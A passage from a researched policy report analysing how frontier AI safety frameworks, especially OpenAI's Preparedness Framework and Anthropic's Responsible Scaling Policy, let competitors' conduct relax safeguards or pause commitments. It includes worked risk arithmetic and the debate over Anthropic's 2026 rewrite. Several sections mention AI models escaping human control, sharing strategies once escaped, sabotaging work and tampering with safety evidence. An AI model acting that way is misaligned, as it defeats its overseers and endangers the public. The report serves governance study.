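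Google DeepMind used the broadest wording. In February 2025, it wrote that adopting its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September but kept the right to adjust its recommended security levels, for instance if a model was not meaningfully different in capability from publicly available models with weaker security. It also said the security recommendations had limited social value unless the whole field applied them. Its 2026 framework still lets it accept a lower security level than it recommends.

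Meta needed no relaxation clause because it built the comparison with other models into its threshold. A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because the scenario could occur with the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test.

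Microsoft considered how much a model would help an attacker beyond the tools already available, including models with freely downloadable weights. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks required a material improvement on "publicly available research or existing tools". Amazon gave internet search as its example and did not specify whether other AI models counted, but GovAI thought they might.

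| Text | What a rival must have done | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scaled so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or be about to | Lower its required safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards in that area, but not to the rival's level |
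| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Made a similarly capable model publicly available with weaker security | Lower its security level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Built a model that makes the same catastrophe possible | Treat its own model as below the critical threshold |

A threshold that compares a model with what others have released is harder to notice than a relaxation clause, because a company has to decide to lower a safeguard to use the clause. Under a threshold like Meta's, a model that would have required a halt one year may not require one the next because someone else has released something similar.

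### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

All of this wording relies on marginal risk, the risk a developer's models add to some baseline. That baseline could be what people can do unaided, the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is often a sensible measure, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate absolute risk well, but they object to using a competitor as the baseline.

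OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's weapons threshold in version 2.0 used the online resources of 2023. Because these baselines had fixed dates, a rival's later release of a dangerous model did not affect whether a company's own model counted as dangerous. Both companies considered rivals afterwards, when they decided how much protection a dangerous model needed.

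Other industries rarely compare themselves with a careless competitor. GovAI's example is an airline asking a regulator for permission to cut its safety measures because another airline has killed more people. European transport regulation does make a comparison, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Biology has a closer parallel, since one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

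### The argument in numbers

The case for relaxing safeguards depends heavily on how the dangers of different models combine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rival's model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year and a developer's better-protected model has a 1 percent chance. If the developer relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 4.9 percent, it is still slightly more protective than the rival.

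If the two dangers are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is

*a* + *b* − *ab*,

where *a* is the rival's risk and *b* is the developer's. The last term avoids counting twice the cases in which both go wrong. Before the relaxation, the total is 5 + 1 − 0.05, or about 6 percent. Afterwards it is 5 + 4.9 − 0.245, or about 9.7 percent.

Relaxing its safeguards raises the developer's own risk of causing a catastrophe by 3.9 percentage points and the total risk by about 3.7 points. The rival's risk makes the total increase only a twentieth smaller. The developer's safeguards would become nearly irrelevant only if the rival were very likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Even if the rival's risk were 90 percent, the same relaxation would add about 0.4 points to the total.

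The result is different if the only danger is deliberate misuse and everyone who wants to misuse a model picks the least protected one. Then all of them already use the rival's model, so the developer's strict safeguards protect nobody, and the total stays at 5 percent when the developer relaxes them.

Real misuse probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose the 5 percent is the risk if every would-be attacker uses the rival's model, and that risk is proportional to the number of attackers. If a fifth of them would use only the developer's model, perhaps because they already have an account, the total risk with strict safeguards is 4.2 percent (four fifths of 5 percent plus one fifth of 1 percent). Relaxing the safeguards raises it to almost 5 percent. If half of them would use only the developer's model, relaxing raises the total from 3 percent to about 4.95 percent. So a company with a very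 popular model has the weakest case for relaxing its safeguards, even if a more dangerous model exists elsewhere.

In the independent case, OpenAI could keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival and still raise the total risk by more than half. OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk, which Anthropic's footnote lacked, should prevent this if OpenAI does the calculation honestly.

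### Which dangers the argument fits

The argument is strongest for protecting a model's weights from theft when an equally capable model is already free to download. A thief would gain almost nothing, so expensive security would bring little benefit. GovAI reads the EU's Code of Practice as allowing this kind of comparison for security, but finds it unclear whether the Code allows it for other safeguards. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is merely badly guarded, because thieves may not have stolen it yet and a second badly guarded model gives them another target. This matters for pauses in particular because inadequate security was what obliged Anthropic to stop training.

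For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions: attackers would have to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from combining it with another. They consider the first two questionable, since an attacker may have heard only of the best-known products, and a downloadable model can be hard to run. They think the third is unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more harmful together than separately.

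The argument for relaxing safeguards when rivals lack them applies poorly to accidents. If a chatbot encourages delusions or gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A rival's lack of safeguards doesn't protect the developer's own customers, so relaxing safeguards exposes more people to harm.

The risks of losing control of different models are close to independent. If two models each have a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent. The risks might overlap somewhat if both models had the same flaw and failed in the same circumstances. But Williams and colleagues also raise the possibility that escaped models could exchange code and strategies, which would make two escapes more harmful together than the sum of the harm each would do alone.

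A relaxation clause limited to weight security and some forms of misuse would therefore be fairly easy to defend. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses cover every capability threshold in their policies, including those for AI that automates AI research, where the main fear is losing control and the argument for relaxing safeguards is weakest.

### What a company would have to know about its rival

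Before relaxing its safeguards, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not matter much overall. None of the frameworks explains how a developer would establish these things.

Anthropic had trouble determining whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, and it would know much less about a competitor's model. Published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and different companies' tests often can't be compared.

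Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A rival may keep some of them secret, and some, for example removing dangerous material from the training data, have little visible effect on a model's ordinary behaviour. Testing one another's models, as companies have occasionally done, would help, but companies lack reliable ways to measure even their own safeguards.

A company is also likely to err towards relaxing its safeguards, because in a competitive market it has a financial reason to overestimate its rival's capability and underestimate its rival's protections. Either mistake would lead it to conclude that it may do less.

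### How standards could ratchet down

GovAI describes two ways these clauses could erode standards, one sudden and one gradual. The sudden one is a race to the bottom, in which one careless company gives all the others a reason to relax their safeguards together. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one developer's model carries a 5 percent risk and four others carry 1 percent each. If the dangers are independent, the combined risk is about 8.7 percent. If all four relax to 4.9 percent, it rises to about 22 percent, even though each of them is still more careful than the first developer.

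GovAI compares the gradual version to a frog in slowly heating water. Suppose five developers each start with a 1 percent risk, for a combined risk of about 4.9 percent. Over a few years, each relaxes its safeguards four times, adding half a percentage point of risk each time and judging every increase too small to be meaningful. Each developer's risk ends at 3 percent, and the combined risk is about 14 percent.

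OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would stop developers from repeatedly relaxing safeguards in response to each other if they could measure each other's risk accurately. But suppose two developers both start at 1 percent risk and each overestimates the other's risk by a quarter. One believes the other is at 1.25 percent and relaxes to 1.2. The other then believes its rival is at 1.5 percent and relaxes to 1.44. If they keep taking turns, the tenth move reaches about 6.2 percent. At every step, the company that relaxed thought it was the safer of the two, and the process didn't need a reckless third company to start it. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent such mistakes, so its protection depends heavily on how rigorous the confirmation is.

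Others shared GovAI's concern. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had warned about "risk creep" in June 2025 and suggested that companies agree on common practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review published that December, also concluded that measuring risk against competitors could let companies collectively weaken their standards. It found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, often without making clear who would make the final decision.

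Williams and colleagues recommended against accepting the practice as standard without much more analysis and public discussion. They proposed no specific remedy, but planned to cover possible solutions in later briefs. They thought both kinds of erosion were more likely without a regulator able to step in or track the total risk.

Anthropic's original policy already contained one partial remedy. It excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, so a developer following that rule cannot gradually weaken its safeguards along with its competitors. However, the developer must sometimes maintain an expensive safeguard that achieves very little.

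### The reaction to OpenAI's clause

Critics reacted to OpenAI's clause within a day. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, speaking about AI companies generally, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause foreshadowed such a race and showed that the company's safety promises were not "carved in stone".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. That change was separate from the clause on rivals' safeguards. Goldman and Kahn reported that he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

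OpenAI argued that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. It said that its promise to stay more protective than the rival would help avoid a race to the bottom, and that the whole approach would reinforce responsible practices across the industry. The first argument is sound for some kinds of misuse, but not for accidents or loss of control, where OpenAI's safeguards keep nearly all their value.

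Some of the framework's sharper critics were milder about this clause than Marcus was. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman called the section on marginal risk good. He did not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than its rivals, but he thought a promise to say so publicly and share evidence was better than no promise. He also suggested that if OpenAI's safeguards were ever inadequate, the clause could make it easier for the company to admit this. Without such a clause, a company with inadequate safeguards would have to admit breaking its policy or pretend that it hadn't.

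Another commentator thought these clauses might act as a deterrent, because a company has less reason to cut its safeguards to get ahead if it expects its competitors to do the same. This resembles the two-developer game, in which cheating on a pause benefits a developer only while its rival keeps pausing. But the retaliation would put the public at risk, and a company that doesn't take the danger seriously may not be deterred.

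The same commentator worried that companies would use the clause as an excuse when the careless competitor was well behind, and that two companies might accuse each other of recklessness. The commentator suggested sensible amendments. OpenAI would have to name the competitor and explain what it had done wrong, and a trusted third party would have to confirm that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the competitor's and that OpenAI had every protection the competitor had, and more.

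### Whether anyone has used such a clause

Williams and colleagues cited no case of a company using one of these provisions. At two of the clearest opportunities to do so since the clauses appeared, Anthropic instead applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra.

Those safeguards used enough computing power to show why a company might want the option to relax them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power to serve customers or do research.

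Even a company that wants to relax its safeguards also has reasons not to invoke a clause formally. It would have to tell the public that it was lowering protections it had previously considered necessary. GovAI points out that this could increase its legal liability, because a company that has recognised a risk and guarded against it would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. It might be liable even if a rival would have caused the same harm anyway. GovAI compares the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working at several asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all the operators liable.

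Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to publicly announce any use of their clauses, so the lack of an announcement is evidence that neither has formally used one. But if OpenAI's advisory group accepts weaker safeguards because rivals' models have raised the baseline, or if Meta decides that its model no longer uniquely enables a catastrophe, outsiders may never find out that a competitor affected the decision.

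Anthropic later made competitors a more prominent part of its policy, and by July 2026 it had a separate appendix of commitments related to them.

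## Anthropic replaces its unilateral pause with one that depends on its lead (February 2026)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the promise that had opened *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now commits to delay its most capable models only when it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or when every close rival can already make a strong case that its own models are safe. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, that Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had been one of the main defenders of conditional pauses in 2023.

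### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers, but the earlier policy required Anthropic to reduce the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever the others did. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Opponents of unilateral pauses had argued much the same in 2023. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

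Anthropic also gave practical reasons in its announcement. It had expected its capability thresholds to produce clear evidence of danger, which would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models fell into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and economic growth.

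Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined security levels for model weights. The strictest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking agencies, and RAND thinks developers cannot currently reach it without help from the national security community. A developer that made such a standard a condition of further training might have to pause until its government helped.

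Anthropic could have kept its pause and made the requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, as critics on LessWrong had expected in 2023. It says it rejected this option because easy requirements would undermine the spirit of the policy. Openly dropping the unilateral pause is more honest, though either option would have let Anthropic keep training.

Williams and Freund mention one more reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Version 3.0 weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic would still be committed to a delay if it found that it had an extremely capable model and a clear lead.

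The collective action argument is a good reason for a company with no lead to promise less. It is much weaker when the company is well ahead, and Anthropic retained a commitment to delay in that case. The argument also has little bearing on safeguards that a company can put in place alone at reasonable cost, as Anthropic says it did with its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic still promises to maintain those safeguards but no longer promises to stop if it can't, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether it would stop.

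### Plans for the company and recommendations for the industry

Anthropic now lists four capability thresholds. For each, it sets out what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low.

| What models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
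| Help expert teams make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security around RAND's SL4 |
| Sabotage important work, because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive systems | Publish an account of the models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
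| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, including in AI | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse critical AI development work, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly | Make a strong argument that no user, insider or model acting on its own will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but won't guarantee it. The gap between what it promises and what it recommends is largest for automated research. Anthropic promises a list of projects, but recommends that the industry demonstrate safety even against the most powerful states and a developer's own chief executive. It says it cannot make guarantees alone about AI that advanced.

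SL4 is a level of security that should stop governments from stealing the weights. According to Williams and Freund, it was Anthropic's own ASL-4 security standard under the old policy, and it now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic also suggests that an agreement between developers could make adequate security easier, because two companies or countries in the same credible safety regime would not need to protect their models from each other.

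Some of Anthropic's own plans come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. One goal was to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027. It met the goal on 6 October 2026 after building an automated system, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

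A public goal without a penalty can still lead to useful work, but it lacks the incentive that Anthropic emphasised in 2023, when unfinished safeguards were supposed to delay training. If Anthropic misses a Roadmap goal, it can continue to train and release models while it explains the failure.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The two remaining promises to delay are in a one-page appendix on competitors. Both depend on a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 as one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The work would have to be in a field, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI, where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power.

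For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example of this doubling, in which effective compute that would normally grow ninefold in a year grows about 81-fold instead. Version 3.1 also added that models qualify if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

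This trigger is much narrower than the ones in the original policy. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has no duty to delay when a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, unless the model is also highly capable in this sense.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do | Duty to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or is about to, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Until the argument is ready, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
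| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Until it has done so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's, at a cost Anthropic could match or beat | Make a significant effort to match it | None |

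When Anthropic is in the lead, it must delay both development and deployment "as needed". Anthropic does not specify whether that would mean stopping all training or only some of it. The safety argument would follow Anthropic's recommendations for automated research, so it would have to cover misuse, theft of the weights, malicious employees and models with dangerous goals. It would also have to account for the possibility that AI models had tampered with the evidence, since the models might be doing much of the analysis by then. A developer could easily need many months to meet this standard.

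Evidence about rivals will often be harder to get. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Companies don't usually announce how close they are to their next model, and a rival hiding its progress would look much the same as one that had made none.

The wording makes this uncertainty count against a delay. The duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that the lead is significant. In 2025, Anthropic did the opposite when it was unsure about Claude Opus 4, applying stricter safeguards as a precaution. That doubt concerned its own model rather than its rivals, but a cautious company could have resolved both doubts in favour of safety.

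Like the conditional pledge in the two-developer game, the promise to match careful competitors applies only if others do their part. But the pledge takes effect once the rival has signed it, while Anthropic's promise requires every relevant rival to be able to make a strong safety argument. If two equally advanced companies had both adopted Appendix A and neither could make such an argument, neither would have to delay, even if both would have preferred to stop together.

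One of them could change this by halting before it had a highly capable model and proving that it had halted. The other would then be in the lead, and would have to delay if it had such a model or was about to have one. A verifiable pause by a rival could therefore oblige Anthropic to pause too, although the rival would have to trust Anthropic's judgement of who was ahead.

Only the scenario about a better safeguard also applies to ordinary models. For example, if a competitor built a more reliable filter against weapons requests and Anthropic could build one for the same money, Anthropic would have to make a serious attempt to do so. It would not have to hold back a release in the meantime.

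### How long a delay would last

Suppose that Anthropic has a highly capable model and needs seven months to complete its safety argument. Suppose also that its nearest rival would need six months to match the model, and that Anthropic does not consider a lead of less than two months significant.

If Anthropic stops development and the rival continues at a steady pace, the lead will be down to two months four months later. The duty to delay ends at about that point, with three months of work on the safety argument still to do. Version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to pause for all seven months if the missing safeguards had taken that long.

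In general, the delay lasts for the smaller of

*a* and *L* − *s*,

where *a* is the time the argument needs, *L* is the lead at the start and *s* is the smallest lead that counts as significant. If *L* is no greater than *s*, there is no delay at all.

| Lead at the start | Smallest significant lead | Length of the delay | Work left on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 3 months |
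| 6 months | 1 month | 5 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 10 months | 2 months | 7 months | None |

The two-month figure is invented, because Anthropic attached no number to "significant". As the table suggests, the choice of number matters a lot, because the same six-month lead could produce a delay of two months or five. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so that person would presumably have to decide what counts as significant, while each extra month of delay reduced the company's revenue and its lead.

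Anthropic also left "soon" undefined, which could determine whether the delay starts. A rival that will have a highly capable model in six months might well count as having one soon. The scenario would then not apply, and Anthropic would not have to delay.

Greenblatt assumed that a leading company would have a lead of two to nine months. A two-month minimum lead would then allow delays of zero to seven months, so Anthropic could complete the seven-month argument only if it had a nine-month lead. It would have more time if rivals slowed down once they no longer had a leader to follow. If a rival took a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project expects of the country in second place, Anthropic could finish the argument with five months of its lead left.

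Anthropic's promise to delay only while it is ahead is easier to keep than its 2023 promise. It would lose income during a delay, but it would never have to let a competitor overtake it. The new promise is therefore more believable, though it applies in fewer situations.

### When Anthropic owes no delay

Several situations in which a model could be dangerous fall outside both promises:

- Anthropic and a careless competitor are both close to a highly capable model, or the competitor already has one.
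- Anthropic is probably ahead but lacks clear evidence that no competitor is close.
- Most competitors can make a strong safety argument, but one that has a highly capable model, or soon will, cannot.
- Anthropic's model is dangerous in another way, such as by helping with weapons, but is not highly capable.

A close race with a careless competitor is the most worrying of these cases because the developer is under the greatest pressure to cut corners. Anthropic deliberately left it out because it is the situation that the collective action argument describes, where Anthropic thinks a delay would achieve little.

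This view is weakest for loss of control, a major fear with highly capable models, because a competitor's unsafe model does not make Anthropic's own safer. Anthropic can reply that it would use a lead better than the competitor would. This may be true, but Anthropic can proceed without anyone outside the company agreeing.

Williams and Freund summarise the change as a reversal of the baseline. Under its 2024 relaxation clause, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them. Under version 3.0, it starts with less demanding safeguards and raises them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same safeguards in a close race, but Anthropic previously had to justify lowering its standards, and now it can keep them lower unless evidence about its rivals requires it to raise them.

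### Going ahead on marginal risk

Even if no delay applies, Anthropic's Risk Report, a public assessment it publishes every three to six months, must describe the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risks from other companies' models.

It has to do more if it finds that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk. The Risk Report must then:

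- compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected its conclusions;
- describe any benefits of keeping its models or developing better ones, including for safety research;
- describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic now allows itself to make this kind of argument, which it ruled out in 2023, but it must do so publicly and in more detail than its 2024 relaxation clause required.

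The approval process is also stricter when marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In these cases, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This gives the trust a veto, whereas the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy itself. In the worked example, Anthropic would probably need this approval after the fourth month if it wanted to go ahead before finishing the safety argument.

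Anthropic did not say who decides whether marginal risk has played a major role, and the officials who write and approve the report have a stake in the answer. They could also justify a high risk mainly by the model's benefits, such as medical research, and mention competitors only in passing. On a literal reading, this justification would not require a vote by the board or the trust, even though the risk to the public would be the same.

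It is also unclear when the two votes must take place. Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports if it publishes a separate discussion of how the model changes the earlier analysis, and the policy does not clearly require the votes before such a release.

Version 3.0 requires a review by outside experts only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not properly judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so the decision could come before the review. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review come first.

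### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing the three scenarios. In version 3.1, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer in cases that Appendix A does not cover. Anthropic said on its policy page that it had always been free to do this and was only making that clearer. The sentence is a useful statement of intent, but Anthropic could strongly consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

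Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This closed part of the gap in outside scrutiny, since the trust no longer has to wait for a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It was apparently still current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on the policy page newer than an August Risk Report.

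By then, the definition of "highly capable" mattered in practice. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say which models or when they would arrive, so outsiders could not tell whether it would "imminently" have a highly capable one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, whether its commitment requires a delay depends on what it knows about its competitors.

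Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a general halt to AI development, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He presented Anthropic's new measures as voluntary steps towards legislation he was proposing, and hoped to formalise them over time.

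## Whether Anthropic broke a promise (February to April 2026)

On the day version 3.0 took effect, TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its safety policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that with AI advancing so fast it had not made sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the extract in Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He denied that the change was a U-turn.

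Many people who follow AI safety closely thought Anthropic had broken a promise. The evidence suggests that Anthropic's rules allowed the change, but that the company had let people believe it would not make one. Several of the angriest critics still thought the change itself was wise.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long defence of it the same day, speaking for himself, not the company. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and begun pushing for the change a month later. He had always seen the 2023 policy as a first version. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, though the process was long and laborious, and that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

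He also wrote that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. He had wanted these policies to make companies build safeguards quickly, to give governments tested rules to adopt, and to build agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked well in one case. Making Claude hard to misuse for weapons required help from many departments, including the engineers who run the production systems and the staff who deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked. Many of them had other priorities, but a published goal backed by the leadership got them to cooperate. Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like it. He was less sure that the result justified the effort.

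People generally understood the old policy to require the next set of safeguards, protection against state-backed hackers, once models could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

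Karnofsky described two kinds of damage from this. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement never took effect. They were also under great pressure not to find that a model had crossed the threshold, because that finding could hurt the company. He did not think his colleagues had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure.

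This is a serious criticism of the old policy from someone who saw it at work. It is also evidence that the pledge had some effect, since a promise that everyone at the company expected to ignore would not have put pressure on risk assessments.

Some readers asked why Anthropic had not kept the policy until it needed the relaxation clause, and then invoked the clause publicly to raise the alarm. Karnofsky thought nobody would have been alarmed, because the evidence of danger was still so ambiguous. He thought other developers would instead have learned that a company can scrap these commitments when they become inconvenient. He preferred to make the change early and explain it.

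### What the text allowed

Anthropic acted within its own procedural rules, because its board had always had the power to amend the policy and no version exempted the pause from amendment.

Karnofsky's claim about the warnings is only partly right. The relaxation clause gave such a warning from October 2024, but version 1.0 had only an exception for an extreme emergency. So for the policy's first year, a reader had no reason to think the pause depended on what other companies promised.

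Karnofsky has been more consistent than the company. His 2024 paper on if-then commitments suggested that early pledges could include an escape clause in case a developer outside the system was close to building more capable models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum and was one of the harshest critics of the change, agreed that Karnofsky had never described the policy to him as a firm promise.

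Williams and Freund take the relaxation clause to mean that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. That is true, but a conditional promise still holds until its condition is met. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy without naming a rival that met the clause's terms.

Anthropic's defence based on the policy's text therefore depends on the power to amend it. That power would have covered any change, including abolishing the policy, so the defence shows little more than that Anthropic followed its procedures.

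### What Anthropic let people believe

Habryka gave the most specific account of what employees had said. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it on 1 April in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, along with many other reactions. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the scaling policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He had been asking them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Many of them denied that the company had ever promised this, and said the scaling policy was the explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers.

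Those conversations were private, but some of the public statements are similar. In 2023, a LessWrong reader complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were "very clear", and called such criticisms lazy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had defended the conditions as clear but had not claimed they would never change. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agreed that critics were taking the exchange out of context.

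They are right on a narrow reading, because the reader had complained about clarity. But few people who read the exchange in 2023 would have concluded that Anthropic might delete the conditions before meeting them.

People outside the company understood the policy as a promise to stop. Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them", according to the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. Even *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a hostile forum post from May 2025, described the company as committed to holding back any model it found too risky until safeguards were in place.

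The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Thomas went further, saying that much of the wording of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism, including of himself.

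On the other hand, Karnofsky was surprised at how few people could say exactly who had promised them what, or which decisions they had based on it. Thomas recalled being fairly open about thinking a unilateral pause was unlikely. Many people never believed the pledge, including the critics who argued in 2023 that Anthropic could always avoid a pause.

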